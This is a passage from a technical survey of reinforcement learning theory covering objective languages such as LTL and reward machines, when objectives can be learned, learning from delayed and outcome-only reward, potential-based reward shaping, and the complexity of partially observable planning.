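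Finding the best policy also differs from evaluating one. Suppose Alice wants the smallest possible range, the robot has just received 10, and it can continue with either 0, 0 or 10, 9. The first continuation has the smaller range on its own, 0 against 1, but including the 10 makes the ranges 10 and 1, so the second is better. An agent that picks the best continuation from each state without regard to the past will therefore choose wrongly. Recording the largest and smallest rewards so far in the state solves this, but it enlarges the state, which Tang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

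### Objectives without numbers

With all these methods, someone still has to choose the rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer systems, replaces them with a statement that is either true or false of an infinite run. The statement combines simple facts about each moment with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Two examples are:

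- G upright: the pole stays upright for ever. This describes a classic control problem in which a moving cart balances a pole.
- F (key and F door): at some point the robot has the key, and from then on it eventually reaches the door.

The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that the statement is true. Unlike a discounted reward machine, the second formula does not take speed into account, so a robot satisfies it whether it opens the door after three steps or a million.

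### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 languages for stating objectives, including Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL. They count one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only policies that choose actions based only on the current state, possibly with some randomness. They determined whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of languages.

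Five languages can each produce rankings that none of the other four can, so the languages can't all be ordered from weakest to strongest. The five are reward machines, LTL, limit-average reward (the long-run average reward per step), regularised RL (which adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as a bonus for randomness) and a scheme that applies an arbitrary function to the expected return.

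Comparing reward machines with LTL shows how this happens. Suppose the robot starts in a hallway, and at each step it walks into the workshop with probability p and otherwise stays. Once in the workshop, it never leaves. Each value of p is a different policy. The LTL objective is "eventually reach the workshop". The reward is 1 on arrival, discounted at γ = 0.99, so the expected return is p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)).

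| p | Probability of ever arriving | Expected discounted return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

LTL ranks all policies with p above 0 equally and the policy with p = 0 below them. No reward machine can produce this ranking, because its expected discounted return is a continuous function of p. Over any fixed number of steps, a small change in p changes the expected total only slightly, and discounting makes the rewards after enough steps negligible. If the return were the same for every p above 0, it would also be the same at p = 0, and that policy would tie with the others.

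When nothing is random, LTL can't put three policies in strict order, as an ordinary reward can, because each run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so every policy scores 1 or 0. Limit-average reward can make the same jump at p = 0 as LTL, but it ignores anything that happens only at the start of a run. The scheme with an arbitrary function can express "arrive with probability at least 0.5, and more than that is no better". No score for individual runs can express this, because any score that gives a higher value to arriving also ranks arriving with probability 0.9 above arriving with probability 0.5.

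A designer may not want these rankings. A robot with p = 0.0001 takes 10,000 steps on average to reach the workshop, and few people would be indifferent between it and one that takes ten. The reward machine's failure to reproduce the LTL ranking may therefore be an advantage here.

Some of the 17 languages can express everything that all five can. The most general allows any ranking of policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive languages can be optimised in general. An algorithm learns efficiently because what it finds out about one policy helps it judge others. If the designer can assign scores to policies arbitrarily, knowing one policy's score may not help predict the others. Subramani and colleagues have not proved their suspicion, and they list the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation as something they did not study.

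Some of their equivalences also depend on unrealistic constructions. For example, they prove that applying a function to each run's discounted return can express any way of scoring runs. The proof uses rewards that give every run a different return. With γ = 0.1, a reward of 1 for sweeping and 2 for oiling, the digits of a return of 1.2112… record the whole sequence of jobs, so the function can give each sequence its own score. A computer that stores 16 digits could record only the first 16 jobs. Another proof needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions.

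The comparison also changes if policies may use memory. In the earlier example of the robot with a morning and an evening shift, one policy tosses a coin to choose the morning job and does the other job in the evening, while a second policy tosses a fresh coin for each shift. Both policies do each job in each shift half the time. Several languages near the top of the ordering depend only on such frequencies, so they can't distinguish the two policies. A reward machine that gives a reward for doing both jobs in a day can, because the first policy earns the reward every day and the second on half of all days.

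### Two buttons that almost never work

An agent may be unable to learn to achieve an objective even if a language can express it. The usual standard for learnability is that the objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must find a policy within ε of the best after a number of steps that we can calculate in advance from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The calculation may not use the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

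Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula meets this standard if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether it is true. For example, "the pole is upright now and at the next step" meets the standard, but "the pole is always upright" and "the robot eventually reaches the workshop" do not.

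Their argument uses two environments. In the first, the robot is in a hallway with two buttons. Each press of one button has a probability p of sending it to the workshop, and each press of the other has a probability p of locking it in a cupboard forever. Otherwise nothing happens. The second environment swaps the buttons. The objective is to reach the workshop eventually. Pressing the correct button until it works succeeds with probability 1, and pressing only the wrong one never succeeds. During training, the robot can return to the start at any time.

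Until a button has worked, the two buildings look identical. Whatever policy the robot then chooses, its chance of having a near-optimal one is at most 1/2 in at least one of the buildings. The chance that no button has worked after N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of failure in that building is at least half of this. To keep it down to δ, the robot needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like and the robot doesn't know its value, no fixed number of presses is always enough. The result holds even if the agent can try any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

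To extend this to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating sequence of events where, after any number of steps, a different continuation could still change whether the formula is true. For "always upright", the pole stays up in the sequence, which makes the formula true, but it could fall at any step and make the formula false. For "eventually reach the workshop", the robot keeps waiting. They prove that every formula without a fixed deadline has such a sequence. They then label the two environments so that the hallway repeats the sequence, one exit continues it for ever, and the other changes whether the formula is true. An agent that could learn the formula could also learn which button to press.

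They also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 steps of experience. For each combination, they estimated the probability that the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best. In the results they show, this probability climbed from 0 to 1 as experience increased, but the amount of experience needed to reach 0.9 rose steeply as p fell. Other algorithms and a second environment gave similar results. This is consistent with the theorem: the algorithms do learn, but a user can't know whether they have learned yet, because that depends on p.

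### Scores that a long enough beginning almost settles

Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable because an event so rare that it is hard to discover also adds very little to the expected return. In the two-button example, if each press of the right button works with a probability of only 0.0001, even the best policy has an expected return of about 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. Pressing the wrong button forever earns 0, which is within 0.01 of the best.

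Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) gave a general condition for learnability in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They define an objective as any function that assigns a score to each infinite run. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every error ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They proved that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

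If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after step H add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 × 0.99ᴴ, which first falls below ε = 0.01 at H = 917. Two runs that agree for the first 917 steps therefore have returns within 0.01 of each other, whatever happens afterwards.

The proof cuts the problem off at the horizon:

1. Choose an error smaller than ε, and find the H that goes with it.
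2. For each possible beginning of H steps, pick one way for the run to continue, such as repeating the same state and action for ever. Use the score of that run for every run with the same beginning.
3. Treat each history of up to H steps as a state. Pay nothing until step H, then pay the score from step 2. This is now an ordinary problem with Markov rewards and a fixed length.
4. Give this problem to an algorithm that other researchers have already proved can learn any problem of fixed length.

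The final policy has two sources of error, the cut-off and learning, and Yang and colleagues allow ε/2 for each. In general ε/3 is safer, because the cut-off can make the learned policy look better than it is and also make the best policy look worse. This changes only the numbers, raising the horizon in the example from 917 steps to 1,026.

Step 3 creates an impractically large number of states. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about 10¹⁴⁶⁹ histories of 917 steps. The theorem permits this because its definition requires only a finite bound. Many objectives have structure that the proof doesn't use. For example, if a reward machine with three states expresses the objective, the agent can track 30 pairs of environment and machine states instead of all those histories.

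The objective "eventually reach the goal" has no suitable horizon. Two runs can be identical for a million steps, or a billion, without reaching the goal, and still score 1 and 0 because one reaches it at the next step and the other never does. A finite number of steps can show that the robot has succeeded, but not that it never will.

A uniformly continuous objective always has a horizon, but an algorithm must also be able to find it. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for *computable* objectives. An objective is computable in this sense if a program can read the run from the beginning and, for any requested accuracy, output a score that accurate after reading finitely many steps. "Eventually reach the goal" is easy to state exactly but isn't computable, because as long as the goal hasn't been reached, the program can't determine whether the score is 0 or 1. Every computable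 objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can calculate its horizon.

Yang and colleagues apply this theorem to three existing kinds of objective, including reward machines and geometric LTL, a variant of LTL in which each "always" or "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at every step. If "eventually reach the goal" expires with probability 0.01 per step, the robot has to arrive before that happens, and the proof gives a horizon of 459 steps for an error of 0.01. When a formula has two such operators, the proof relies on both expiring at the same step, so the horizon grows to about 46,000.

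The third kind turns an ordinary LTL formula into rewards with adjustable discount factors. As the factors approach 1 in the right way, the best policy for the rewards becomes the best policy for the formula. Yang and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that such objectives are learnable for any fixed setting of the factors. Here they prove it for one of these methods and say that the same strategy works for others.

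This doesn't contradict the result about LTL, because at any fixed setting the agent is learning a slightly different objective. Suppose one route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while another always arrives on the twentieth step. The second is better under LTL. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.9 and 0.83, so the agent chooses the first. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this, but the agent chooses the risky route again if the safe one takes a thousand steps. Being sure that γ is high enough therefore requires knowing the environment.

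Uniform continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. In a counterexample from the same paper, every run scores 1 except the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's grow longer. This objective has no horizon, because any beginning of that sequence could still continue differently. But any policy that ignores the past has zero probability of producing the sequence in a finite environment, so the agent can succeed without learning anything. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that is learnable for a reason like this.

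### Recovering guarantees with more information

The impossibility proof relies on events that may be arbitrarily rare. If the agent knows a lower limit, usually written p_min, on the probability of every possible transition, the proof no longer works. With p_min = 0.01, an agent that has tried an action 459 times without seeing a particular result can be 99% confident that the result is impossible. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses such a limit to work out, with any chosen level of confidence, which transitions exist.

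*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can pursue any LTL formula in two stages, once it has paired the environment with a suitable automaton. It first finds the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. To do this, it only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. It then maximises the probability of reaching one of those states. "Eventually reach the goal" is therefore the central case, because a method that learns it can learn the rest of LTL.

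Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to know p_min, because it tries smaller and smaller guesses. At stage k it uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess for p_min, its permitted error and its permitted probability of failure. It then gathers enough experience to meet those targets, as long as the true p_min is no smaller than the guess. Suppose the true p_min is 0.01 and, among deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, the best beats the next best by 0.001. The guess is low enough from stage 7 onwards. From stage 10 the permitted error is smaller than the gap, so a policy within that error must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 10 onwards add up to 1/512, so the algorithm will probably never choose a wrong policy again. More generally, because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes with probability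 1.

The agent never finds out which stage it needs, because that depends on p_min and the gap. The guarantee is therefore weaker than PAC-learnability and does not contradict the result of Yang and colleagues. It is stronger than some earlier guarantees, such as being regret-free. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a regret-free algorithm may still produce a non-optimal policy infinitely often.

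Le and colleagues (2024) took another approach and converted the formula into a limit-average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average reward, for a class of objectives that includes LTL. Learning still requires extra information after the conversion, because average reward isn't PAC-learnable without further assumptions either. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) argues that earlier LTL methods have proofs of optimality but need too much experience, and that it is unclear how to choose the settings the proofs require. Shao's own algorithm also has a proof of optimality and learns from less experience.

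Rare events also make it hard to check a policy supplied by someone else. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study certificates that a policy reaches its target with probability 1. A certificate gives each state a non-negative number that falls, on average, by at least some fixed amount at every step outside the target. If the robot moves from the hallway to the workshop with probability 0.1 per step, we can give the hallway 10 and the workshop 0. After one step from the hallway, the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9, a fall of 1. Since the average can't keep falling by a fixed amount without going below 0, the robot reaches the workshop with probability 1.

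Until someone sees the robot enter the workshop, they cannot tell whether the probability of it entering is very small or zero, and if it is zero, no certificate exists. Akshay and colleagues prove that without further information, no algorithm can learn a certificate, or check a given one, within a number of samples fixed in advance. If p_min is known, an algorithm can learn a certificate by estimating the transition probabilities and calculating the expected number of steps to the target. They derive how accurate the estimates must be to guarantee that the certificate holds in the real environment. In their experiments, certificates often held even with less accurate estimates.

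The guarantee requires a value for p_min. The author of a simulator can read it from the code, but nobody knows the smallest probability that matters for a real door that occasionally sticks. If the guess is too high, the guarantee no longer holds.

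## Proofs about learning from delayed reward

Chess may be hard to learn from wins and losses because the reward is delayed, because there are far too many games to search through, or because a single win or loss contains little information. Several proofs separate these causes, and delay alone adds much less difficulty than the other two.

### One right answer among many

Hutter describes an environment with no delay. The agent chooses one of N outputs on each turn. One output always earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. A failure rules out only the output the agent tried, so the agent can only work through the outputs in some order. For any order, there is an environment in which the rewarded output comes last, after N − 1 failures.

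Hutter expresses this number in terms of K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the right output (its Kolmogorov complexity). For most of the N outputs, no program much shorter than log₂ N bits exists, so N is roughly 2ᴷ. The limit he proved for a reward-maximising agent that predicts a sequence is of the same order.

No algorithm can improve on this worst case without outside information. If the answer has 20 bits and an earlier observation reveals 15 of them, only 32 candidates remain. Hutter points out that the relevant complexity is what remains given everything the agent has observed, in any form.

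### How much information a reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. Hutter uses this to estimate how much slower learning becomes in his problem with 18 objects if the agent sees no complete examples. The agent then has to get all the information about R, the relation between objects and properties, from the rewards. It therefore needs at least about K(R) trials, where K(R) is the Kolmogorov complexity of R, but it can need far fewer if it sees complete examples.

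Hutter's argument is informal, but we can support it by counting. After t pass-or-fail rewards, there are at most 2ᵗ possible records of success and failure, so a deterministic agent that faces fixed questions can reach at most 2ᵗ different conclusions. The 18 objects and 8 properties form 144 pairs, and an arbitrary relation needs one bit for each pair. An agent that must be able to learn any such relation therefore needs at least 144 rewards. (Hutter's own relation follows simple rules, so its K(R) is smaller.)

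A reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If one trial in 1,000 succeeds, each reward carries about 0.011 bits on average, so collecting 144 bits would take about 12,600 trials. For this reason, Hutter expects learning chess from wins alone to be unacceptably slow in practice, and suggests showing the program sensible example games first.

Delay can also reduce the information available. An episode with a pass-or-fail reward at each of 20 steps provides up to 20 bits, but a single pass-or-fail reward at the end provides at most one.

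### A lock with 20 presses

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses. Opening it gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

If the lock gives no feedback until the last press, opening it is Hutter's problem with 1,048,576 possible outputs, each a sequence of 20 presses. The agent may fail 1,048,575 times, using about 21 million presses, before it opens the lock.

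Now suppose that a light comes on after each right press, and that a wrong press ends the attempt. The reward still arrives only at the end. An agent that keeps a record can repeat the presses it knows are right, then try a button at the first unsolved position. If that button is wrong, the other one is right. The agent fails at most once at each position, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt. With 40 presses, it needs at most 41 attempts, while the lock without lights has about a trillion sequences. The reward is equally late in both locks, but the lights let the agent see its progress.

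If the right button works only nine times out of ten, the agent has to try each button more than once. General algorithms deal with this by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions, which makes them explore systematically. The number of attempts they need still grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

Visible progress doesn't help an agent that explores at random. Random presses still open the lock only once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and a typical attempt gets about one press correct before it fails. Favouring the actions that have earned the most so far doesn't help either, because every action has earned 0, and it can make things worse. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. If ties go to the left button and the correct sequence contains ten lefts and ten rights, the chance of opening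 the lock on each attempt is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, or about 6 in 100 trillion.

Policy-gradient methods, which make the actions from high-return episodes more likely, have the same problem. The simplest, REINFORCE, multiplies each update by the episode's return, so the policy doesn't change until the lock first opens. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, note that when exploration is difficult, the amount of experience such methods need can grow exponentially with episode length. They conjecture that adding an exploration bonus would solve this.

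### Learning from the total alone

Delay can also make it unclear which actions earned the reward. Suppose the lock accepts all 20 presses and then displays how many were right. The agent can press left 20 times, note the score, and then change one press at a time. The score rises if the change was right and falls if it was wrong. After 20 attempts the agent knows the correct sequence, because it can work out the last press from the first score, and the 21st attempt is perfect.

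Efroni and colleagues study the general version of this problem. After an episode of H steps, the agent knows which states it visited, which actions it took and the total reward, but not the individual rewards. Each episode gives a noisy equation, in which the total is the sum of each state–action pair's unknown reward times the number of times the agent used that pair. With S states and A actions, the agent can estimate the SA unknown rewards by least squares. Sometimes the equations can't separate two rewards, because every possible episode that includes one action also includes the other. This does no harm, because dividing the same sum differently between the two rewards wouldn't change any policy's return.

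They measure performance by *regret*, which adds up, over K episodes, how far the agent's expected return falls short of the best policy's. Their bounds on regret, without constants and logarithms, compare with the best possible rate for ordinary feedback as follows:

| Feedback | Transition probabilities | Bound on regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total only, with an algorithm that is generally too slow to run | Known | SAH√K |
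| Total only, with a faster algorithm | Known | (SA)^(3/2) H√K |
| Total only, with a faster algorithm | Unknown | S²A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K |
| Every reward | Unknown | H√(SAK) |

(The third bound assumes that SA is at least H.) In every case, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so the agent learns. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the third bound, for learning from totals alone, is about 570 times the fourth, which would mean 320,000 times as many episodes for the same average shortfall. The real gap may be much smaller, because the third bound is only an upper limit for one algorithm. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of √(SA) to the method they used to make that algorithm fast to run, and leave open whether the remaining factors are necessary.

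No term in these bounds grows like 2ᴴ. The bounds rely on the assumption that the outcome is a sum of rewards for individual steps. The original lock without lights violates this assumption because it rewards only the complete sequence.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduce the feedback further, to one label of "good" or "bad" for each episode. They give an efficient algorithm whose average shortfall still goes to zero, provided the labels come from a parametric model, meaning a formula with unknown coefficients. Such a model helps with the lock, where even random exploration is enough if the chance of a "good" label equals the fraction of presses that were right. Each right press then raises the chance by 5 percentage points. After 4,000 random attempts, the agent can compare, for each position, the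 attempts in which it pressed left with those in which it pressed right. Choosing the button with more "good" labels gives all 20 right presses with a probability of about 98%.

### Outcome reward and process reward

Developers who train language models to reason can grade either the final answer alone (outcome reward) or every step of the reasoning (process reward). Grading every step takes far more human effort. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome data is inherently less useful to an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

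Their method uses half of the episodes to find rewards for individual steps that add up to the recorded totals. It then labels the other half with these rewards and passes them to any algorithm that expects process reward. Suppose there are n episodes and M candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. Up to constants, the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's return by at most

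H^(3/2) × √(C log M / n).

C measures how well the data covers the policy. It is the ratio of how often the policy visits a state–action pair to how often the recorded episodes do, taken at the pair where that ratio is largest.

The obvious analysis would compare whole episodes instead, which can give an exponentially larger ratio. If the data comes from random presses on the lock that displays a score, it contains the right press half the time at each position, so C is 2. But the ratio for whole episodes is 1,048,576, because the complete right sequence appears on average only once in that many episodes.

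It is surprising that the smaller number is enough, because errors in a fitted reward can cancel. The reward might be 0.5 too high for an early step and 0.5 too low for a later one. The fitted totals would then match the data, but the total for a policy that combined the steps differently would be wrong. The proof uses the fact that in an MDP, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If the data includes several routes to a state, each with a different error, the same continuation can't cancel all of them, so some totals will be wrong. A good fit therefore has nearly the same error on every route to a commonly visited state. A policy that stays among such states has a small total error.

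Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome reward is statistically no harder than learning from process reward, up to polynomial factors in the episode length H. Those factors may still matter when data is expensive. In their bound, the number of episodes grows as H³, so doubling H multiplies it by eight.

Coverage can also fail. In the lights example, the right policy always reaches the last position, but random button presses get there once in 524,288 attempts, and the next press is right half the time. C is therefore 1,048,576, which makes the bound useless. Language models have a similar problem if the state contains all the text so far, because the state then records every step that led to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C is essentially the ratio for whole episodes in this case. Their result is more informative for a robot whose path can't be inferred from its position.

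Some developers produce process rewards automatically by letting a model finish the task many times from each intermediate step and averaging the outcomes. This estimates the step's Q-value, the expected total reward from that step onwards if the model continues as usual. Using Q-values as rewards counts later rewards more than once. Suppose route A earns 1 on the first of three steps and nothing afterwards, while route B earns 0.6 on the third step only. Route B has a Q-value of 0.6 at every step, for a total of 1.8. Route A has Q-values of 1, 0 and 0, so the agent chooses B even though A earns more.

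Jia and colleagues prove that *advantages* avoid this error. The advantage of a step is its Q-value minus the expected total before choosing that step. If the model normally takes route A, then A has a total advantage of 0 and B has −0.4. For any new policy, the advantages along an episode add up, on average, to its expected return minus the old policy's, so maximising them also maximises the original return. When returns lie between 0 and 1, maximising Q-values instead can produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least 1/3.

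### When two steps are enough to make learning hard

An agent that explores for itself has to collect data that covers good policies. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about C′dH³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return. C′ is the coverage that the best possible data could achieve for all the policies under consideration, and d measures the size of the families of functions the agent uses to represent rewards and values. The bound assumes that these families contain the true functions and are rich enough for the intermediate calculations. It is about H times larger than the bound for a comparable algorithm with process reward. The algorithm also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round, although the paper gives a simpler version for environments without randomness.

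The agent has to estimate the rewards and decide where to explore at the same time. In one of their examples, only the second of two actions matters:

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both rows give action 2 a total of 0.39, so an agent that has tried only action 2 can't tell the rows apart. If it settles on the false rewards, it considers action 2 best and never tries action 1, which would have earned 0.40. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this by favouring explanations with a high predicted return. The predicted return is 0.40 under the true rewards, so the algorithm tries action 1 and learns that the false rewards are wrong.

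They also prove that learning from outcome reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from process reward. The agent picks from a long list of directions in d-dimensional space, and one hidden direction is the best. The first reward rises as the choice gets closer to the hidden direction, and the second falls. With process reward, the agent sees both rewards and can use them to judge how close it is, so it needs about d²/ε² episodes. With outcome reward, it sees only the total, where the two effects cancel, so the expected total is 2/3 for every direction except the hidden one, which has 7/9. The agent then faces Hutter's problem of finding one right answer among many, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with d.

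An episode has only two steps, and the agent knows in advance where each action leads. The difficulty comes from adding the rewards together, so it can be severe even when the delay is as short as possible. (The upper bound still holds, because C′ is also exponentially large here.)

### Do longer episodes require more experience?

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the experience an agent needs must grow polynomially with the length of the episode, even when there are finitely many states and the agent can see which one it is in. Wang (2020) refuted this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* by proving that logarithmic growth is enough if the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

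Later work removed even the logarithm. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, give an algorithm that gets within ε of the best return after about

SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε

episodes, however long each episode is. (This again leaves out constants and logarithms, none of which involve H.) When ε is small, the first term dominates. It matches the lower limit for contextual bandits, which are problems where each action has an immediate reward and no effect on later states. For an agent that needs high accuracy, then, having to plan ahead adds almost nothing to the experience required.

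This result relies on several assumptions. The transition probabilities are the same at every step, so a longer episode provides more data about the same unknowns. If they could change from step to step, a longer episode would have more unknowns to learn, and regret would have to grow with H. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the reward function. Finally, they limit the total reward per episode to 1, so the permitted error is proportional to the maximum reward. If an episode could earn up to 1,000 units, an error of 0.01 on this scale would be 10 units.

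The second term can be enormous. The 20-press lock with lights has 22 states (0 to 19 lights, open and failed) and two actions, so S⁸A³ is about 440 billion, and trying every sequence would be far quicker. S⁸A³ falls below the number of sequences only for locks of about 50 presses or more. An earlier bound has S²A, which is only 968 for this lock, in place of S⁸A³, but it also has a factor of log H. That factor is only about 14 when H is a million, so the earlier bound is much better for this lock unless episodes are astronomically long.

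All these results assume that the agent can start again after each episode. Hutter gives an example where it can't. The agent's first action takes it either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every later step, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In one environment action 0 leads to heaven, and in another action 1 does. No agent can be sure of doing well in both, however long it runs, because it can't go back once it has learned which action was right.

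### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who finds that a reward arrives too late can add bonuses for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

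γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in the change-in-score reward, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (This requires γ below 1 and bounded potentials. If episodes can end, the final state needs a potential of 0.) The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

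In a modified version of the lock, a wrong press turns off all the lights and sends the agent back to the start, and opening the lock ends the episode. Let Φ be the number of lights that are on divided by 20, with γ = 0.99. A right press immediately gives a reward between 0.04 and 0.05, and a wrong press with k lights on gives a reward of −k/20. An agent that considers only the next reward can find the right button at each position by trying both. Opening the lock without a mistake still has a return of 0.83, exactly the same as without the bonus.

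If the designer instead rewards each right press with 0.05 and doesn't penalise wrong ones, opening the lock straight away has a return of 1.74. But the agent can get a return of 4.77 by pressing 19 right buttons, then a wrong one, and repeating this forever, so the best policy never opens the lock. With the potential, the wrong press would carry a penalty of 0.95, and the discounted extra rewards around the loop would add up to zero.

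Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe similar failures. A bonus for balancing a bicycle can make it optimal to ride in circles if turning towards the destination risks a fall. A robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball can earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

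Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the reward, may change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use such a bonus safely. For example, in the original lock, where a wrong press ends the attempt, adding 0.05 for each right press does no harm because there is no loop.

Using advantages as rewards works for the same reason as potential-based shaping. Without discounting, if Φ(s) is the expected total reward from s under some policy, then the original reward plus the shaping term is, on average, that policy's advantage.

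Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as an initial guess. An agent that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Shaping therefore helps only as much as the designer's guess does. In the lock without lights, the agent sees only the number of presses so far. A potential based on that number gives the same bonus for either button, so the agent still has up to 1,048,576 sequences to try.

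## Proofs about hidden states and unseen rewards

The lock without lights takes so many attempts because the agent can't see whether its earlier presses were right. In other environments, the agent sees the state but not always the reward. For example, a robot can't see its reward when the supervisor who grades its work has gone home.

A hidden state makes it hard to choose actions even if the agent knows every reward and probability in advance. Unseen rewards are a problem only for an agent that has to learn them from experience.

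### Beliefs and memory

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that fetches mail. It can't tell whether mail has arrived unless it is in the mail room, and even there its sensor sometimes misses the mail. Suppose mail is waiting half the time, and the sensor detects it with probability 0.8 and never gives a false alarm. After one reading of "no mail", the probability that mail is waiting is

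(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17,

and after two such readings it is about 0.04. The robot might sensibly look again after one reading and leave after two, although the readings are identical. A policy that depends only on the latest observation can't do this.

Instead of remembering every reading, the robot can keep a *belief state*, the probability of each state given the history. The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so we can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP. This MDP is difficult because it can have infinitely many states. Chattopadhyay and Ray (2009), in *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes*, point out that a finite MDP has finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, while beliefs form a continuum. From a known start, an agent can reach only finitely many beliefs in a fixed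 number of steps, but every history may lead to a different one.

The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and some problems need very little memory. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, mention a well-known maze in which one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy.

### A small environment that contains a hard formula

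Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. It contains NP, so planning in a POMDP is at least as hard as SAT and probably harder. If the agent sees the state, planning takes only polynomial time.

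Planning is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing at all. A plan is then only a list of actions, whereas a plan that uses observations needs a branch for everything the agent might see. Observations can therefore make planning harder, even though an agent with some observations can do at least as well as an agent with none.

Lusena and colleagues show where the difficulty comes from with a construction in which the environment picks one clause of a formula at random and hides it from the agent. The agent then sets the variables one at a time, and succeeds if its values make the hidden clause true. If it could see the clause, it could always succeed by setting one of that clause's variables to make it true. Because it can't, it is only sure to succeed if its values satisfy every clause. If the formula has m clauses and no assignment satisfies them all, the agent fails with probability at least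 1/m.

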